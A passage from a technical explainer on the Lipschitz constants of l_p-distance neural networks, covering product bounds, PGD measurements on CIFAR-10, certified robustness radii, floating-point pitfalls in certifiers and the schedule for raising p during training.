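The factor is now n^(1/p), where n is the number of outputs instead of the number of inputs. It is also tight. Neurons that share one weight vector attain it, since their outputs all change by the same amount. With different weight vectors, the layer approaches this factor as inputs get very far from all of them, because the directions to the weight vectors become nearly identical. Images are bounded and so don't reach this limit, but the constant over all inputs is still n^(1/p).

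For the CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, working in the l_p norm gives a factor of 5,120^(1/8) for each of the five hidden layers and 10^(1/8) for the output layer, a product of 278. Converting the l-infinity perturbation at the input multiplies this by 3,072^(1/8), which gives a bound of 757. This is larger than 568 by a factor of 10^(1/8) because the l_p norm measures the ten scores together. Classification only requires a limit on how far each score can move, so measuring the scores one at a time removes the extra factor and brings the bound back to exactly 568.

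The objection is partly right. If the perturbation has a bounded l_8 norm, no conversion is needed at the input, and the factor of 2.73 disappears. But the five hidden layers still contribute a factor of 2.91 each, even with no mismatch of norms, so the bound on each score is 208 times the l_8 norm of the perturbation.

No l_q norm between the layers gives a smaller constant than the l-infinity norm. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, both measured in an l_q norm with q at least p, converting the input from l_q to l_p contributes a factor of n^(1/p − 1/q), and combining the n outputs contributes n^(1/q). The product is n^(1/p) for every such q, including infinity. If q is smaller than p, converting the input adds no factor, but combining the outputs contributes n^(1/q), which is larger than n^(1/p). For 5,120 inputs and outputs at p = 8, the total factor is 2.91 for q = 8, q = 16 or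 q infinite, and 8.46 for q = 4.

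## How close the bound comes to the true constant

Over all possible inputs, the Lipschitz constant of every l_p-distance network equals the product of its layers' constants, whatever its weights, so the product bound is exact. But images fill only a small part of the input space, and the amplification near an image depends on the weights. With some weights, it reaches the full bound. In trained CIFAR-10 networks evaluated at p = 8, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found amplification of up to 183, a little under a third of the bound of 568.

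### Weights that attain the bound on images

Suppose every weight vector and every bias is zero, and the input is a uniform grey image (t, …, t) with t between 0 and 1. Each first-layer neuron then outputs d_1^(1/p)·t. Because these outputs are equal, the second layer also receives a vector with equal coordinates, which is the kind of input it amplifies most, and the same happens in every later layer. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, each of the ten final distances is 568t, so brightening the image by one step of 1/255 raises all ten by 2.23.

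This network attains the bound, but the perturbation does not affect the classification. It shifts all the scores equally, so the margin between any two classes stays at zero. Unequal biases in the last layer would give one class a higher score, but the difference would not change with t either.

Changing two weight vectors in the last layer is enough to make the margin move. Give one class the vector (−M, …, −M) and another the vector (M, …, M), where M is larger than any output h of the last hidden layer. With the other weights at zero, h is at most 195 on valid images, so M = 200 will do. The two final distances are

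d^(1/p)·(M + h) and d^(1/p)·(M − h).

When h rises, one distance grows and the other shrinks by the same amount. The two scores therefore move in opposite directions, each by 568 times the change in t, so the margin between them changes by 1,136 times the change in t. Biases can keep the other eight scores too low to affect the margin. No network of this shape can have a margin that changes faster, because a margin is the difference between two scores and neither score can change faster than the bound.

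The large weight M reverses a neuron's response, so that the output falls when the inputs rise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues use a large weight in the same way at p = ∞ to build a neuron that outputs the negative of one of its inputs, as a step in proving their approximation theorem.

### Inputs far from the weights

If inputs may be arbitrarily large, the weights do not need to be special. Take any l_p-distance network and feed it (t, …, t) with t much larger than all its weights. By the triangle inequality, the output of a first-layer neuron differs from d_1^(1/p)·t by at most ‖w‖_p + |b|, which does not depend on t. The second layer therefore receives nearly equal inputs, with an error that stays bounded as t grows, and its own weights add another bounded error. After the last layer, each distance is

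(d_1 · d_2 · … · d_L)^(1/p) · t + a bounded error.

Moving the input from the origin to (t, …, t) changes it by t in the l-infinity norm. The resulting change in each score, divided by t, tends to the product bound as t grows. No smaller constant can therefore hold for all inputs, so the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant. The same argument at infinite p gives a constant of exactly 1.

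Unusually, the global Lipschitz constant of a distance network has a one-line formula. In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants can be far above the true constant. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports that computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers.

The global Lipschitz constant is the wrong number for judging a network's behaviour on images. At p = 8, a neuron with many standard normal weights reaches 97% of its maximum amplification when every input equals 10, but colour values in images are at most 1. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the term "effective Lipschitz constant" for a constant that takes only the data distribution into account. Training can change this effective constant, though not the global one.

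### Why amplification can be lost between layers

Near an image, a network's local Lipschitz constant can be smaller than the bound for two reasons. The coordinates of x − w may differ in magnitude, which lowers the local constant of a single neuron. The neurons in a layer may also require different input perturbations to reach their maximum output change.

A small example with p = 2 isolates the second effect. The input is x = (0.5, 0.5), the first layer has two neurons, and the second layer has one neuron whose weights are zero. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so the product bound is 2. If both first-layer neurons have w = (0.1, 0.1), then x − w is (0.4, 0.4) for each, and both outputs rise when the two inputs rise together. The gradient of the final output is (1, 1), which has an l_1 norm of 2, so the network attains the bound.

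If the second neuron's weights are instead (0.1, 0.9), its difference becomes (0.4, −0.4). The coordinates are still equal in size, so the neuron on its own still amplifies by √2. The second layer still receives two equal values and also amplifies by √2. But raising the second input now raises one neuron's output and lowers the other's, and these effects cancel in the final distance. The network's gradient is therefore (1, 0) and its local constant is 1, half the bound, even though every neuron amplifies by its maximum.

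In the CIFAR-10 network, the 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer share the same inputs. The true constant can come near the bound of 568 only if most of the neurons that influence a score respond strongly to the same perturbation. The architecture doesn't force trained weights to produce this response near an image, so whether they do has to be measured.

### The measurement on trained networks

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran that measurement to check whether their bound describes real networks. They trained the six-layer CIFAR-10 network in two ways, once with the hinge loss of the original work and once with their own combination of losses. Both runs raised p to infinity in the usual way. They then set p back to 8 without changing the parameters, and for each test image x they estimated

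(1/ε) · max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖_∞ over all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε,

where g is the vector of ten scores and ε = 1/255. This is the largest change in any score that a perturbation of one brightness step can cause, divided by the size of the step.

Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for a network this large, so they searched for it with PGD. For each of the ten classes, they looked for the perturbation that changes that class's score most. Each search took 20 steps of size ε/4, so it could cross the allowed range in eight steps. The table gives their results, each also expressed as a share of the bound and as an average factor per layer (its sixth root).

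| Training and statistic | Amplification found | Share of bound | Factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, average image | 123.5 | 22% | 2.23 |
| Hinge loss, largest | 168.4 | 30% | 2.35 |
| Combined loss, average image | 121.5 | 21% | 2.23 |
| Combined loss, largest | 183.4 | 32% | 2.38 |
| Product bound | 568 | 100% | 2.88 |

An average of 123.5 means that one brightness step can move a score by about 0.48. The amplification is fairly uniform across images. With the hinge loss, the largest value is only 36% above the average, so a few unusual images cannot account for that average. The two losses give almost the same average, although they lead to quite different certified accuracies once p is infinite.

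Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe the average as "close to the theoretical upper bound". That description is generous, because the bound is 4.6 times the average for the hinge loss and 3.1 times the largest value found with either loss. Dividing a margin by the bound, 568, instead of that largest value, 183, gives a radius less than a third as large.

The bound looks closer when considered per layer. The largest measured value corresponds to an average factor of 2.38 per layer, about 83% of the 2.88 that the bound allows, and over six layers this difference compounds to a factor of three. The product bound would equal the largest measured value at p of about 9.7 and the hinge-loss average at about 10.5, so the bound at p = 8 is off by roughly two units of p.

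If the differences x − w in every layer were normally distributed, a typical neuron would reach 65% of its maximum at p = 8. Six such layers would amplify a perturbation by a factor of about 44 in total, even if the same perturbation were the worst for every neuron in a layer. The measured averages are almost three times that. In these networks, at these settings, the differences must therefore be more even in size than normally distributed values, and the worst perturbation must be largely the same for all neurons in a layer.

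The exact ratio hardly matters for this experiment, which tested whether finite p makes the constant large on real images or only in theory. In the networks tested, a perturbation changed a score by more than 100 times the perturbation's own size, so the constant is large on real images too.

### What an attack can miss

Each measured value is a lower estimate because PGD can miss the worst perturbation, and the maximum over test images is a lower estimate of the maximum over all images. For the network with the largest measured value, the true constant on images therefore lies between 183 and 568, and the experiment cannot narrow this range.

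Small ordinary networks give some idea of how wide such gaps can be, because their exact constants can be computed. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* compared several estimates with the exact constant for networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Over l-infinity balls of radius 0.1, the largest gradient norm at randomly chosen points was 42% too low on average. The product of layer norms was 213% too high, or about three times the exact constant. For networks trained on synthetic data, the random-sample estimate was 33% too low and the product was about eleven times too high.

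If the PGD estimate for the distance network were also 42% too low, the true value would be about 316 instead of 183, still well below 568. This comparison is rough because the networks have different architectures and very different sizes. PGD searches for a bad perturbation instead of sampling at random, which should bring its estimate closer to the true value.

### Resetting p after training

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also measured different networks from the ones whose constant they wanted to know. They wanted the constant for the early phase of training, when p is 8, but they took the weights from the end of training and put them back into neurons with p = 8. The original schedule for CIFAR-10 keeps p at 8 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then continues for 700 more while p rises to infinity. Their own schedule continues for 1,200 more.

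At the start of training, the amplification near an image is probably much lower than the measured values. The initial weights of −10 bring the local constant of the four layers between hidden layers down to about 1.02 at p = 8. Only the first and last layers can then amplify much, by factors of at most 2.73 and 2.91, so the product for the whole network is below 10. The appendix gives 568 as the constant at the beginning of training, which is correct over all inputs but not for inputs near images. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the local constant rises during the first 100 epochs.

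The reset may itself have raised the values. The shift step after each hidden layer subtracts a stored mean, which by the end of training matches the distances at infinite p. Distances are larger at p = 8, so the stored mean would be too small, and nearly all of a layer's outputs would be too high.

For a neuron whose 5,120 differences are standard normal, the l-infinity distance is about 3.9 and the l_8 distance about 5.2, so after subtraction the output is too high by about 1.3. Suppose the next layer also has standard normal weights. If its inputs are centred on zero, a uniform rise makes some differences larger and others smaller in size, and the effects nearly cancel. If its inputs are all too high by 1.3, most of the large differences are positive, and a uniform rise of epsilon increases every neuron's output by about 2.1 epsilon. Because these outputs rise together, the same pattern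 continues in the following layer. This is a weaker form of the zero-weight example, where every layer reaches its bound.

The effect may not have occurred in the actual networks, and its size there is unknown because trained weights are not standard normal. The appendix states that the parameters stayed the same but does not mention the stored means, and re-estimating those means at p = 8 would have removed most of the shift. Either way, the measured values are valid lower estimates for the networks as evaluated, but weaker evidence about a network in the middle of training at p = 8.

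### Scores and margins

The attack maximized the change in one score at a time. A prediction changes only when one score overtakes another, so the change in the margin between two scores is more useful to measure. The margin can change by as much as twice the largest change in a single score, as in the example with −M and M, or not at all, as in the example where all scores move together.

An amplification of 123.5 could come with margin changes of up to 247 times the perturbation, or with much smaller ones if most of the movement is common to all ten scores. Which of these occurs cannot be determined from the published numbers. The smaller changes are plausible because a uniform shift in the hidden layers would tend to move all ten scores together. Running the same attack on score differences would answer the question. Each image has nine differences to attack if one of the two scores always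 belongs to the correct class.

### Measuring without an attack

As with a single neuron, the l_1 norm of a score's gradient gives the largest rate at which a small l-infinity perturbation can change that score. The local constant of the whole network at x is therefore

K(x) = max over j of ‖∇g_j(x)‖_1.

Backpropagation computes all ten gradients in ten backward passes, while the attack needed 200 gradient steps per image. For a margin, the same calculation applies to the gradient of the difference between two scores. Brau and colleagues also use this gradient to bound the difference's Lipschitz constant.

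Unlike K(x), the attack measures an average rate of change over a step of 1/255. Either number may be larger. The gradient can be steeper elsewhere within the allowed range, and after several layers of amplification even one brightness step is no longer a small change. The constant over a region is the largest gradient norm in it, so one could also search for the input with the steepest gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) does this with a standard optimizer to check the constants of common activation functions. Such a search still gives a lower estimate, for the same reason as PGD.

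Gradients would also show what causes the gap between a distance network's bound and K(x). Multiplying together the largest local constant K(z) of each layer gives an upper estimate of K(x) at that image. The gap would come mainly from differences of unequal size within single neurons if this product were far below 568, and mainly from neurons that respond to different perturbations if the product were near 568 but K(x) were much lower.

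No later work seems to have made such a measurement for finite p. Research on distance networks has since mostly focused on designs with a Lipschitz constant of 1, for which there is little reason to measure it. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extends the l-infinity-distance network to a broader class with the same guarantee, and *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) uses l-infinity-distance neurons because they are 1-Lipschitz by design.

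## What a large constant does to a robustness certificate

For a given margin, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so a network with K = 568 gets a radius 568 times smaller than a 1-Lipschitz network. The network may still be no easier to fool, because its margins may also be larger and its certified radius may be far smaller than the true distance to the nearest image that changes the prediction.

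### From the constant to the radius

Let g_y be the score of the correct class and g_j the score of any other class. If a perturbation δ changes no input coordinate by more than ε, no score changes by more than Kε. In the worst case g_y falls by Kε while g_j rises by Kε, so

g_y(x + δ) − g_j(x + δ) ≥ margin − 2Kε.

The right-hand side is positive, and the prediction therefore holds, as long as

ε < margin / (2K).

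The factor of 2 is specific to the l-infinity norm, under which both scores can move by the full Kε at once. In the general formula that Brau and colleagues give, the factor becomes √2 when the l_2 norm measures both the input and the scores. The l_2 norm of the change in the two scores is then at most Kε, so in the worst case each score moves by Kε/√2.

The table applies the formula to the product bounds of the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The third column uses a margin of 48/255, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues train for when they want robustness at 8/255.

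| p | K | Certified radius at a margin of 48/255 | Margin needed to certify 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 24/255 | 0.063 |
| 1000 | 1.05 | 22.8/255 | 0.066 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 10.9/255 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 4.9 | 4.9/255 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 24 | 1.0/255 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 568 | 0.04/255 | 35.6 |

A margin of 48/255 certifies a radius of 8/255 only if K is below 3, which for this network requires p above about 46. At p = 8 the certified radius is 0.04/255. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255 in some colour value, so no other 8-bit image lies within that radius and the certificate is worthless for stored images. To certify a change of one brightness step at p = 8, the margin would have to exceed about 4.5.

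### Why an attack cannot supply K

The certificate is a proof only if K is at least as large as the amplification between x and every input within the radius. PGD gives a lower estimate of that amplification, so using its estimate as K can make the certified radius too large. Replacing 568 with 183, roughly the largest value that PGD found at p = 8, would make a margin of 35.6 appear to certify a radius of 24.8/255 instead of 8/255. If the amplification somewhere in that region were 400, a perturbation of 11.4/255 might be enough to change the prediction.

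The PGD search also covered only perturbations of one brightness step around test images. A certificate for a radius of 24.8/255 requires a bound that holds over a region about 25 times as wide, and around images outside the test set too. A local constant would be acceptable if someone had proved that it holds over the whole region.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that underestimating a Lipschitz constant can make most of a certifier's robustness guarantees false. They examined a published certifier for GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues that trains ordinary ReLU networks to have large margins relative to their Lipschitz constant under the l_2 norm. They trained a digit classifier without any robustness measures, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those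 of the last, which leaves the true constant essentially unchanged. A bug in the certifier's code made it compute far too small a constant for the altered network. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to perturbations of l_2 norm up to 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, Tobler and colleagues found a perturbation within that limit that changed the prediction.

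Even with the bug fixed, the certifier could have underestimated a layer's Lipschitz constant. Under the l_2 norm, that constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which the certifier estimated by power iteration. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so it gives too low a value if stopped early. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the norm from above.

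A distance network needs no such estimate, because its product bound follows from p and the input counts. Its certifier could still have another flaw they found, which was to approve any output whose scores were all equal, at any perturbation size. A margin of zero certifies nothing, so margin/(2K) has to be strictly greater than ε.

### Does a large constant mean a fragile network?

Contrary to the usual argument, a large K doesn't necessarily mean that a small perturbation can change the scores a lot, and a large change in the scores may leave the prediction the same.

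The K in a certificate is an upper bound, and the actual amplification near images may be several times smaller. Proving a sharper bound increases the certified radius but doesn't change how robust the network is.

Even when the scores move by Kε, the prediction changes only if they move relative to each other. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, call bounds of this kind pessimistic because they allow for every output change of size Kε, including those that no permitted perturbation can produce.

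The network with all weights equal to zero is an extreme case, because any change to the input changes all its class scores by the same amount. If unequal biases in its last layer give one class a lead of 1, the certificate at p = 8 is only 0.22/255, yet no perturbation of any size changes the prediction. The network is useless as a classifier because it assigns every image to the same class.

A certificate can be less conservative if it bounds each score difference directly. Tobler and colleagues compute a separate constant for every pair of classes and require the margin over each other class to exceed that pair's constant times ε. For a distance network, this constant is at most 2K, and it is 0 in the zero-weight example.

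Showing that a network is fragile takes different evidence. A perturbation that changes the prediction is conclusive. The gradient of a score difference can also suggest fragility. If its l_1 norm at an image is G, a perturbation of size about margin/G should make the two scores equal, provided the gradient doesn't change much over that distance, so a large G suggests fragility only if the margin is small by comparison.

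### Rescaling the network

K also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides K by 1,000 without changing any prediction, so a small K is not proof of robustness either.

The same idea turns any l_p-distance network into a 1-Lipschitz one. Replace each neuron in layer l by a normalised neuron,

d_l^(−1/p) · ‖y − w̃‖_p + b̃,

where d_l is its number of inputs and y its input vector. The neuron's constant under the l-infinity norm is now 1, so the product bound is 1 as well. To keep the predictions, the weights and biases must shrink along with the values passing through the network. Let S_l = (d_1 · … · d_l)^(−1/p), with S_0 = 1, and set

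w̃ = S_(l−1) · w and b̃ = S_l · b.

If the inputs to layer l are S_(l−1) times their old values, then y − w̃ is also S_(l−1) times its old value. The normalised distance is then S_l times its old value, and adding b̃ makes the output S_l times its old value. The input images are unchanged, so by induction this holds in every layer.

Normalising the neurons of the CIFAR-10 network at p = 8 divides its final scores by 568. A margin of 35.6 at K = 568 becomes 0.063 at K = 1, and both certify a radius of 8/255. The large constant at finite p is therefore partly a matter of convention. A normalised neuron averages the p-th powers of its coordinate differences instead of summing them, and only the sum grows with the number of inputs.

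Normalisation doesn't tighten the bound, though. Near a typical test image, the PGD search found amplification of about a fifth of the bound at p = 8, and rescaling leaves that fraction unchanged. In an l-infinity-distance network, by contrast, each neuron's output changes with exactly one of its inputs, except at ties. The gradient of each score then has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so the score's local constant equals the bound at almost every input. Both networks are 1-Lipschitz, but the normalised one may be unable to separate its scores as quickly near images.

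### Large constants with large margins

Since rescaling changes margins and K by the same factor, only their ratio matters for certification. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a training method for ordinary networks under the l_2 norm. Earlier methods were designed to keep K small, which also compresses the scores. Because the standard logistic loss has a fixed scale, compressed scores can leave training images too close to the decision boundary. The 2023 method divides the scores by K inside the loss and sets the loss's scale from the desired radius. K can then take almost any value, with only light pressure to keep it from growing without limit.

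Two convolutional networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 had scores with Lipschitz constants of 709 and 72. They certified 61.3% and 61.4% of test images at an l_2 radius of 36/255, so a tenfold difference in K made no visible difference to certification. The same two architectures trained with GloRo certified 58.4% and 59.6%.

Losch and colleagues also make the stronger claim that forcing the constant too low makes the decision boundary too smooth and reduces accuracy. To test this, they measured K after the scaling inside the loss, so that it wouldn't depend on the units of the scores. For the second architecture, K was 7.4 with GloRo and 11.6 with their loss. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, GloRo's boundary was visibly too smooth to separate two interlocking crescents at the full margin, while their loss gave a boundary that separated them perfectly.

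But a higher constant didn't always help. When they applied their loss to a much larger network whose layers all have constant 1, the scaled constant rose from 6.7 to 10.6, but certified accuracy fell from 65.8% to 65.5%. They attribute the lack of improvement to the network's original loss, which already had similar properties.

None of these were distance networks, so the accuracies don't carry over to p = 8. Their bounds were also much tighter. For the network with K = 709, a lower estimate of the constant reached 78% of the upper bound, compared with at most 32% in the PGD measurements on distance networks. A large constant doesn't reduce the certified radius if the margins grow in proportion, but a bound that exceeds the real amplification by some factor shrinks the radius by that same factor.

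### Are global constants too crude?

A global constant covers every pair of inputs, including inputs that look nothing like images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) for the view that certification needs local constants instead. But Huster and colleagues object only to the bounds then in use for ReLU networks, above all the product of layer constants, and they argue that global constants could in principle give much better certificates.

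The main example from Huster and colleagues is the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has constant 1 under the l-infinity norm, but the second adds two numbers and has constant 2, so the product bound is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that along a line through the input space, the total of all changes in a ReLU network's slope, plus the absolute slopes at both ends, is at most twice the product bound. For |x| this total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so no choice of weights can bring the product bound below 2. A function that keeps oscillating, such as sin(x), would need an infinite bound, although its Lipschitz constant is also 1.

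Penalising the product bound of a small digit classifier during training enlarged its certified region at first. Heavier penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region, on both training and test data.

Distance neurons don't have this particular weakness. A single neuron with one input and w = 0 computes |x| with Lipschitz constant 1 for every p. Feeding its output into a second such neuron with w = 1 gives ||x| − 1|, which has three corners, and the network's product bound is still 1. By the theorem of Huster and colleagues, a ReLU network computing the same function must have a product bound of at least 4.

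Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a global Lipschitz constant of 1 is enough to certify an entire dataset if its classes are far enough apart. Suppose every two images from different classes are more than 2r apart in the l-infinity norm. Then some two-layer l-infinity-distance network classifies every image correctly and certifies it at radius r.

The proof builds a nearest-neighbour classifier. The first layer has one neuron for each of the n images, with that image as its weight vector and a bias of zero, so the layer outputs the distance from the input to each image. In the second layer, the neuron for class j has weight C for the images of class j, weight 0 for all others, and bias −C. C is four times the largest absolute colour value in the dataset, so it is at least twice the distance between any two images.

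When the input is an image from the dataset, an image of class j at distance t contributes |t − C| = C − t, which is at least C/2. An image of another class contributes its distance, which is at most C/2. The largest contribution therefore comes from the nearest image of class j, and after the bias is added the output is

g_j(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest image of class j).

The construction uses these outputs as scores without reversing their sign. For an image in the dataset, the correct class scores 0 because the image is its own nearest neighbour. Every other class scores below −2r, so the margin exceeds 2r. When K = 1, half the margin exceeds r.

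For CIFAR-10, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues take r = 0.106 from earlier measurements. This is about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. Most images would allow a larger r, since Huster and colleagues report that 95% of them are at least 0.392 from the nearest image of another class.

The network is also not unreasonably large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first layer would hold about 154 million weights, compared with 121 million in the whole trained network. A version of the proof for deeper networks needs at most 16,154 neurons in each hidden layer of a six-layer network, about three times the width of the trained network.

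The theorem does not cover generalisation. The network certifies the images it has stored, and for a new image it can only compare distances to them. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any colour value, so shifting an object sideways by a few pixels can put an image as far from the original as an image of something else. Huster and colleagues had already proved a similar result for two classes, using a function built from distances, and they expected that function to generalise poorly.

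The proof also specifies the weights directly, so it is not evidence that gradient-based training would find equally good ones. It also requires p to be infinite. At p = 8, a two-layer network of this shape would have a Lipschitz constant of about 10.6, and its second layer would combine the distances to many images instead of selecting the nearest.

Huster and colleagues concluded by calling for "universal Lipschitz networks", which can represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and have a tight bound. L-infinity-distance networks nearly fit that description, so the two papers conflict less than the citation suggests. But the complaint about crude bounds applies near images at p = 8.

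### Rounding errors

All of these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that the slack in a Lipschitz bound doesn't always absorb the rounding errors. He tested the formally verified certifier he had developed with Tobler and Syeda on ReLU networks that run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier does its own calculations in exact fractions.

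For three normally trained networks he found false certificates, but only for images placed almost exactly on a decision boundary and at l_2 radii between about 4 · 10^−8 and 2 · 10^−6. At radii used in practice, a search over 8-bit images around certified test images found no false certificates.

The outcome changed when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and biases don't enter the Lipschitz constant. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding errors on numbers this large can obscure the small differences between scores. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within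 the radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

A larger K cannot repair this. Rounding can move a score by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the computed function has no finite Lipschitz constant of the kind the certificate needs. Murray instead keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts two error terms from the margin. One bounds the rounding error at the image itself and the other bounds it at every input within the radius. In the notation used here for the l-infinity norm, the condition becomes

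margin − 2Kε − (error at x + largest error within ε of x) > 0.

His formulas for the error terms cover layers that compute weighted sums, so distance networks would need their own. The error terms should normally be tiny for an l-infinity-distance network, because each neuron rounds only one subtraction and one or two additions. Taking absolute values and finding the largest one involve no rounding. With values of ordinary size, 32-bit arithmetic would shift a margin by roughly 10^−5 over six layers, compared with the 0.063 needed to certify 8/255. At p = 8, each neuron also computes and adds thousands of powers, and later layers can amplify the resulting errors.

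Murray's manipulation would probably work on distance networks too, though nobody seems to have tried it. Adding one million to a hidden neuron's bias and to the matching weights in the next layer leaves every difference x − w unchanged in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding could put each hidden value off by up to 0.031. At K = 1, errors of that size could shift the margin by 0.0625, nearly as much as a certificate at radius 8/255 requires.

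## Training with small p and a large constant

Distance networks are trained at finite p because the l-infinity distance gives almost none of the weights a gradient. This makes the Lipschitz constant large for about half of the training run, and the loss function first used with these networks works badly under that schedule. A different loss raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%. It is less clear whether the large constant caused the original loss to perform poorly.

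### Why infinite p is hard to train

Except at ties, the output of an l-infinity-distance neuron depends only on the input farthest from its corresponding weight. During gradient descent, only that weight therefore receives a gradient, and only that input passes gradient back to the previous layer.

The margin of an image depends on two scores. At infinite p, each score responds to only one neuron in the last hidden layer, which responds to only one in the layer before, and so on back to the image. A training image therefore gives a nonzero derivative to at most 12 weights in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, two per layer. Even if all 50,000 training images reached different weights, one epoch would change only 600,000 of the 121 million, or 0.5%. This estimate ignores the shift step, which subtracts an average over a batch of images and so links them. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained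 at infinite p from random weights, they saw fewer than 1% of the parameters change in an epoch.

At finite p, every weight that differs from its input gets some gradient, but a larger p concentrates the gradient on the weights that differ most. If one weight differs from its input by 10% more than another does, it gets about twice as much gradient at p = 8 and about 12,500 times as much at p = 100.

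The l_p-relaxation uses this by raising p while training with l_p-distance neurons. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested it on the plain CIFAR-10 network and on a version that replaces the last distance layer with two ordinary layers, adding their training techniques one at a time. The table shows certified accuracy at 8/255.

| Training | Distance network | With two ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite p throughout | 7.02% | 27.76% |
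| Rising p | 32.56% | 29.71% |
| Rising p, initial weights of −10 | 32.71% | 35.02% |
| The same, with l_2 weight decay | 29.01% | 32.49% |
| The same, with l_p weight decay | 33.30% | 35.42% |

Almost all of the plain network's improvement comes from letting p rise. Without a rising p, the network classified only 28.21% of unaltered test images correctly, so it had hardly learned the task. With two ordinary layers on top, a rising p on its own adds only two points. This version may learn something even at infinite p because the ordinary layers send gradient to all 5,120 of their inputs. That version also used a different training loss.

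Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero during training, also had to be adapted. The usual l_2 form shrinks every weight by the same proportion. The l_p form multiplies the shrinkage of w_i by (|w_i|/‖w‖_p)^(p−2), so at large p it acts almost entirely on the largest weights, which have the most influence on the distance.

### The schedule for p

Training has three phases. For the first 100 epochs p stays at 8. It then grows exponentially to 1,000, and for the last 50 epochs it is infinite. Zhang, Cai and colleagues gave the middle phase 650 epochs, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later gave it 1,150. If the middle phase lasts T epochs, then t epochs into it

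p = 8 · 125^(t/T).

| p | Product bound K | Epoch of 800 | Epoch of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 568 | up to 100 | up to 100 |
| 16 | 24 | 193 | 265 |
| 32 | 4.9 | 287 | 430 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 380 | 595 |
| 128 | 1.5 | 473 | 760 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 750 | 1,250 |
| infinite | 1 | after 750 | after 1,250 |

The bound falls to 2 after about 398 epochs in the shorter schedule and 627 in the longer one, so in both cases K may exceed 2 for roughly half the run.

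The weights can move most in the first half of training, when the Lipschitz constant is larger. In the longer schedule, the learning rate starts at 0.03 and decays towards zero along a cosine curve. It is below 0.5% of its starting value when p reaches 1,000, so the weights can undergo little more than fine adjustment in the last 50 epochs, the only ones in which the network is exactly 1-Lipschitz.

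Changing p also affects the optimizer. Both groups of runs use Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. At large p most gradients are so close to zero that the usual constant, 10^−8, would outweigh them, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use 10^−10. They also shorten the period that the running estimate covers by a factor of ten, because gradients computed when p was much smaller are gradients of a different function.

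### How the hinge loss fails

The original loss for the plain network was the hinge loss, which for one training image is

max(θ − margin, 0).

Zhang, Cai and colleagues set the hinge threshold θ, the margin at which an image stops contributing to the loss, to 80/255. With K = 1, a threshold of 16/255 should be enough, because a margin above 16/255 certifies a radius of 8/255.

When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues repeated this training, only 1.62% of the training images ended with a margin above 80/255. Even after 4,000 epochs, the share was below 2.5%. The original runs classified 65.51% of the training images correctly, so the network did learn to classify many of them, but nearly always with margins below the threshold.

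If almost every image is below the threshold, the maximum in the formula has no effect and the loss is roughly

θ − (average margin over the training set).

Changing θ now only adds a constant to the loss, so the loss contains no information about the radius to be certified. An extra 0.01 of margin lowers the loss by the same amount on every image. Raising the margin of a badly misclassified image from −0.50 to −0.49 counts as much as raising another image's margin from just under 16/255 to just over it, although only the second change increases certified accuracy.

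That explains why the loss is a poor guide at the end of training, but not why the threshold had to be so high. Lower thresholds gave worse results, and below about 48/255 certified accuracy fell even on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause.

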